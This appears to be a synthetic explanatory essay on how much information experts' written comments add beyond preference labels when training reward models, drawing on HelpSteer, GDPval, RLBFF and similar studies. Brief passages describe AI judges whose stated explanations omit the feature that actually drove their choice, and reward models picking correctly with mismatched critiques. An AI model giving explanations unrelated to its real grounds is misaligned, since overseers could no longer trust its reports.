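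The label records only the first sentence of the lawyer's comment. In the rest, the lawyer identifies the fault, where it is, how serious it is and how to fix it, and notes that A is otherwise clearer. A reward model trained only on "B over A" may learn to penalize anything that sets A apart, including its clarity. A developer who has the comment can correct one rule and leave the others unchanged.

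### Length and relevant information

Shannon later estimated, from how well people could guess the next letter of a text, that English carries roughly one bit per character. The lawyer's comment has about 260 characters, or about 260 bits. This doesn't make the comment worth 260 labels, because many of those bits only determine its wording, such as "relies on" or "cites", and its first sentence adds nothing for a buyer who already has the label.

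The relevant information in a comment is the amount by which it reduces uncertainty about a stated question. If X is the answer to the question, Y the label and T the text, the comment adds

I(X;T|Y) = H(X|Y) − H(X|Y,T),

which is the uncertainty left after the label minus the uncertainty left after both. Suppose a developer wants to repair answer A, and the possibilities in each row below are equally likely and independent until the comment arrives.

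| Question about answer A | Possibilities | Bits the comment adds |
|---|---|---|
| What kind of fault does it have? | 8 | 3.0 |
| Which paragraph is the fault in? | 10 | 3.3 |
| How serious is it? | 3 | 1.6 |
| Which repair would work? | 4 | 2.0 |
| All four | 960 | 9.9 |

The comment supplies 9.9 relevant bits, about 4% of its length but almost ten times the most that a label can carry.

For other questions, the same comment adds less. The label already shows which answer this lawyer preferred, so the comment adds nothing there. If the buyer wants to know which answer is better, a label with an 18% error rate gives 0.32 bits, and the comment can add at most the remaining 0.68. The comment helps mainly by giving the buyer something to check. For example, a paralegal who couldn't judge the two answers can still look up whether the rule is in force.

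Real comments vary in length. Wang and colleagues asked HelpSteer2 annotators to justify each preference, and the justifications selected for training averaged about 495 characters. For HelpSteer3, they limited annotators to a sentence or two, and the average was 215.

How much a buyer learns from the text also depends on how the buyer reads it. In HelpSteer2, a search for common words such as "accurate" linked 12.9% of justifications to correctness, while a language model found correctness discussed in 61.4%. Some annotators also wrote that the two responses were equal, an answer the form didn't allow.

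### How GDPval used its experts' reasons

The professionals who compared work for GDPval also explained their choices in writing, which gave more information than the win rates that could be calculated from their picks alone. Patwardhan and colleagues used these explanations to sort the AI models' losses by type of fault, leaving the type blank where the reason was unclear. Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 lost most often because they failed to follow instructions. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting, and GPT-5 and Grok 4 made the fewest accuracy errors.

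Knowing that many of GPT-5's failures were obvious formatting errors, the researchers wrote a prompt telling it to convert its files to images and inspect them before submitting. With this prompt, the black squares that had appeared in more than half of its PDFs disappeared, and the share of PowerPoint files with egregious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%. GPT-5's win rate rose by 5 percentage points.

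Sorting keeps only a small part of each justification. Each loss could have only one type, so a spreadsheet with a wrong total and a broken layout was counted under only one of those faults. Sorting into four types (instruction-following, formatting, accuracy and "unclear") records at most 2 bits per loss.

The researchers needed the follow-up review of GPT-5's losses, mentioned earlier, to measure severity. Reviewers rated the work catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, in about 3% of ratings, bad in about 26%, and acceptable but weaker than the human's in nearly half. A win rate counts each of these as one loss. A buyer who needs to know how serious faults are should ask every annotator about severity directly, because annotators may not mention it in free-form comments.

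### Training on labels with and without reasons

The preferences in HelpSteer2 allow a direct test of human-written reasons. Wang and colleagues trained versions of a 70-billion-parameter model to compare two responses. One version wrote a full justification, another wrote a single sentence stating the preference, and a third gave only the verdict.

| What the model learned to write | RewardBench overall | Good against great chat answers | Mathematics and code |
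|---|---|---|---|
| Full justification | 88.1 | 82.2 | 84.9 |
| One-sentence statement | 88.4 | 78.7 | 85.3 |
| Verdict only | 90.0 | 80.0 | 90.9 |

Learning the justifications lowered the overall score by 1.9 points. The researchers suggest that the model inferred the reasons more effectively than people explained them. They also warn that the dataset was small, at about 6,600 tasks, and that annotators wrote without a set format. Most of the loss came from mathematics and code, but the full justifications helped on the chat comparisons most like the training data.

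The training method may also explain part of the loss. The model had to reproduce the annotator's text word by word, and only a few of the roughly one hundred words gave the verdict, so most of the training signal concerned phrasing.

An earlier study, *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales* (Just, Jin and colleagues, 2024), got a much better result from text, but the text was written by a language model. The researchers asked the model to explain existing preference labels, then trained on the labels and explanations together. On one dataset, ordinary DPO needed about 9,000 pairs to beat the starting model in 60% of comparisons judged by GPT-4o, while DPO with explanations needed about 3,000. A model trained on explanations shuffled among unrelated pairs lost 99% of comparisons with one trained on the correct explanations, so the content of the explanations mattered.

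The threefold saving is little evidence of what an expert's comment is worth, because in the main experiments the 7-billion-parameter model being trained wrote the explanations itself, from the two answers and the label. These explanations give a buyer who already has the model, the answers and the label no new evidence about what people prefer. They may have helped by drawing attention to features such as conciseness. In that dataset the preferred answers were shorter on average, and the model trained with explanations wrote answers less than a fifth as long as the one trained without them.

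The bound that Just and colleagues prove on how much worse a model does on new cases than on its training data has a similar limitation. It is tight only if knowing the label leaves little uncertainty about the explanation. The lawyer's comment would leave about 260 bits of uncertainty. Under that condition, the fault, its location and the repair count as irrelevant, because they aren't needed to predict the label.

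### Checking a model's reasons against an expert's

Many newer reward models write a critique of both responses before they pick one. A preference label can check only the pick, and a model that guesses will be right half the time. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) compared such critiques with the human-written ones in HelpSteer3. When the models picked the response people preferred, their critiques did not match the main points of the human critique 26% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On mathematics problems, which have far more than two possible answers, the models almost never reached a correct answer by invalid reasoning.

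Some of the mismatched critiques may have been sound, since a response can have more than one fault. The researchers therefore labelled 49 critiques as correct or incorrect by hand and tested whether language models could reproduce the labels. Gemini 2.5 Pro classified 73% correctly on its own and 92% when it could compare their main points with a human critique. GPT-5 mini improved from 49% to 86%. The sample is small, but the gains are large, and they came from information in the human critiques that the models had not inferred from the two responses.

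Wang and colleagues then gave a 7-billion-parameter reward model a bonus whenever it picked the right response and its critique matched the human one. A second model learned to predict the bonus for pairs without human critiques. Accuracy improved on all seven tests. The paper reports that the average rose from 61.6% to 64.8%, but the seven scores it lists for the improved model average 63.4%, so the gain was about 1.9 points.

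This method reduces a paragraph of criticism to a bonus that the model either gets or doesn't, which adds at most one bit. The lawyer's comment would show that a critique had missed something, but not that the missing point was the repealed rule. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, tested how much this reduction matters. They used 60,000 labelled pairs, of which 12,000 also had human critiques from HelpSteer3, and averaged the results over seven tests.

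| Training signal | 4-billion-parameter model | 12-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 65.9 | 67.4 |
| Critiques reduced to a score, on the 12,000 pairs alone | 65.9 | 66.6 |
| Critiques reduced to a score, with predicted scores for the other pairs | 66.3 | 67.2 |
| Critiques kept as key points | 69.2 | 70.3 |

Reducing the critiques to a score gave almost the same result as using labels alone, while keeping their main content added about 3 points. The run in the second row used only a fifth of the pairs and still nearly matched training on all 60,000 labels. Either the critiques made up for the missing labels, or 12,000 labels were already enough. A run on those 12,000 pairs without critiques would show which explanation is right.

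A larger language model turned each human critique into a list of points that a good critique should cover. Another model learned to write similar lists for the pairs without human critiques. During training, a checker marked each point as covered, missing or wrong in the reward model's own critique. If every attempt on a pair picked the wrong response, the reward model received the points it had missed, but not the right pick, and tried again. With labels alone, the model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail.

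The improvement came only partly from human text. The model that wrote the lists kept learning during training, partly from the preference labels. When Li and colleagues stopped it from learning, the larger model's average fell to 66.7, below the result for labels alone. The language model that prepared the lists may also have contributed its own knowledge. Another test gives better evidence that the critiques helped. The researchers kept all 60,000 labels the same and raised the number of pairs with critiques from zero to 12,000, and performance improved as the number of critiques grew.

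Other methods let the model read the text directly. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes two such methods for language models that will receive no feedback once in use. In one, the model revises its answer after reading a comment, then learns to produce the revised answer on the first attempt. In the other, it learns to predict the comment. Either method could, in principle, use the location of the problem and the suggested fix in the lawyer's comment, both of which a score discards.

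### Whether the stated reason is the real one

People can give a respectable reason for a choice they made on other grounds. The HelpSteer2 guidelines told annotators to put instruction-following and correctness ahead of formatting and clarity. Only 5.9% of their justifications discussed stylistic qualities such as friendliness or humor. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the guidelines kept annotators focused on substance, but annotators may also have learned from them which reasons to write down.

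The same annotators preferred the second response on 41.6% of tasks and the first on 36.5%. Better models may have written more of the second responses, or annotators may have favored the response they read last. An annotator influenced by the order probably wouldn't notice it, let alone mention it in a justification. Similarly, the clinicians described earlier, whose picks partly followed surface features, might have explained their choices in terms of accuracy.

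Researchers can show the problem more directly with AI judges by changing one feature and checking whether the explanation mentions it. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026) did this with judges of recorded speech, altering features such as loudness and emotion. The judges' explanations often used generic language from the scoring criteria and did not name the altered feature. People may be better or worse at this than AI judges.

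A reason can be useful even if it didn't cause the choice. A lawyer might choose answer B and write that answer A relies on a rule the legislature has repealed. If the rule has been repealed, A is wrong, whatever made the lawyer choose B. The lawyer's true motive matters to a buyer of the data who wants to predict the lawyer's other choices, but much less to one who wants to correct the answer.

A buyer can also test a stated reason by correcting the fault and asking for a new comparison. The lawyer wrote that the rest of A was clearer, so A should win once it cites the current rule. If the lawyer still picks B, something else probably influenced the first choice. The lawyer may remember the comment and feel obliged to be consistent with it, so a better test is to show the original pair to some of the lawyer's colleagues and the corrected pair to others.

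With enough preference labels, a model can find plausible reasons for the preferences without any written ones. Lv and colleagues consider these labels too coarse to give detailed feedback on long reports, so they trained a model to write scoring criteria for each research question. The model earned a reward when its criteria ranked the report experts preferred above the other. But any criteria that ranked the two reports correctly would earn that reward, so "cites current law" and "has more headings" would do equally well if the preferred report did both. The researchers added a separate reward for criteria that an AI judge considered relevant and coherent.

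### When experts write different things

Experts disagree in their written comments as well as in their preference labels. Up to three annotators commented on each response in HelpSteer3. In *RLBFF*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used a language model to turn these comments into yes-or-no judgments, such as "accuracy of information: yes". They kept a judgment only if every other annotator of that response had raised a similar point. About 100,000 of the 1.2 million judgments, or 8%, met this criterion.

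The filter probably removed many comments that differed without contradicting each other. One lawyer may mention the repealed rule and another a missing deadline, and both can be right. Labels can't differ in this way, because two labels on the same pair can only repeat or contradict each other. A filter of intermediate strictness worked best. A looser one nearly tripled the training data and a stricter one cut it by two-thirds, and both lowered the reward model's scores.

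Mistakes reduce the information in a comment, as they do in a label, but a comment can still carry more. In the earlier example, naming the right fault out of eight gave 3 bits. If the lawyer names the wrong fault 18% of the time, and any of the other seven is equally likely, the comment still gives 1.8 bits, while even an error-free label can give at most 1 bit about any question.

The extracted judgments also trained a better reward model than plain preferences did. On the same prompts and responses, it scored 83.6 on the RM-Bench test, compared with 78.5 for a Bradley–Terry model, and 76.3 on JudgeBench, compared with 68.9. Its scores were high partly because Wang and colleagues specified which quality it should judge in each part of the tests. When they had it judge only the accuracy of information throughout, the scores fell to 81.9 and 70.9, still higher than the Bradley–Terry model's.

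A buyer who uses preference labels to measure the benefit of comments can miss it. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compared answers that language models had improved with and without a user's feedback. The versions written with feedback fixed more of the problems the user had raised, but in most settings an AI judge preferred the versions written without it. A developer who revises answer A after reading the lawyer's comment should therefore check whether it still cites the repealed rule, as well as which version a judge prefers.
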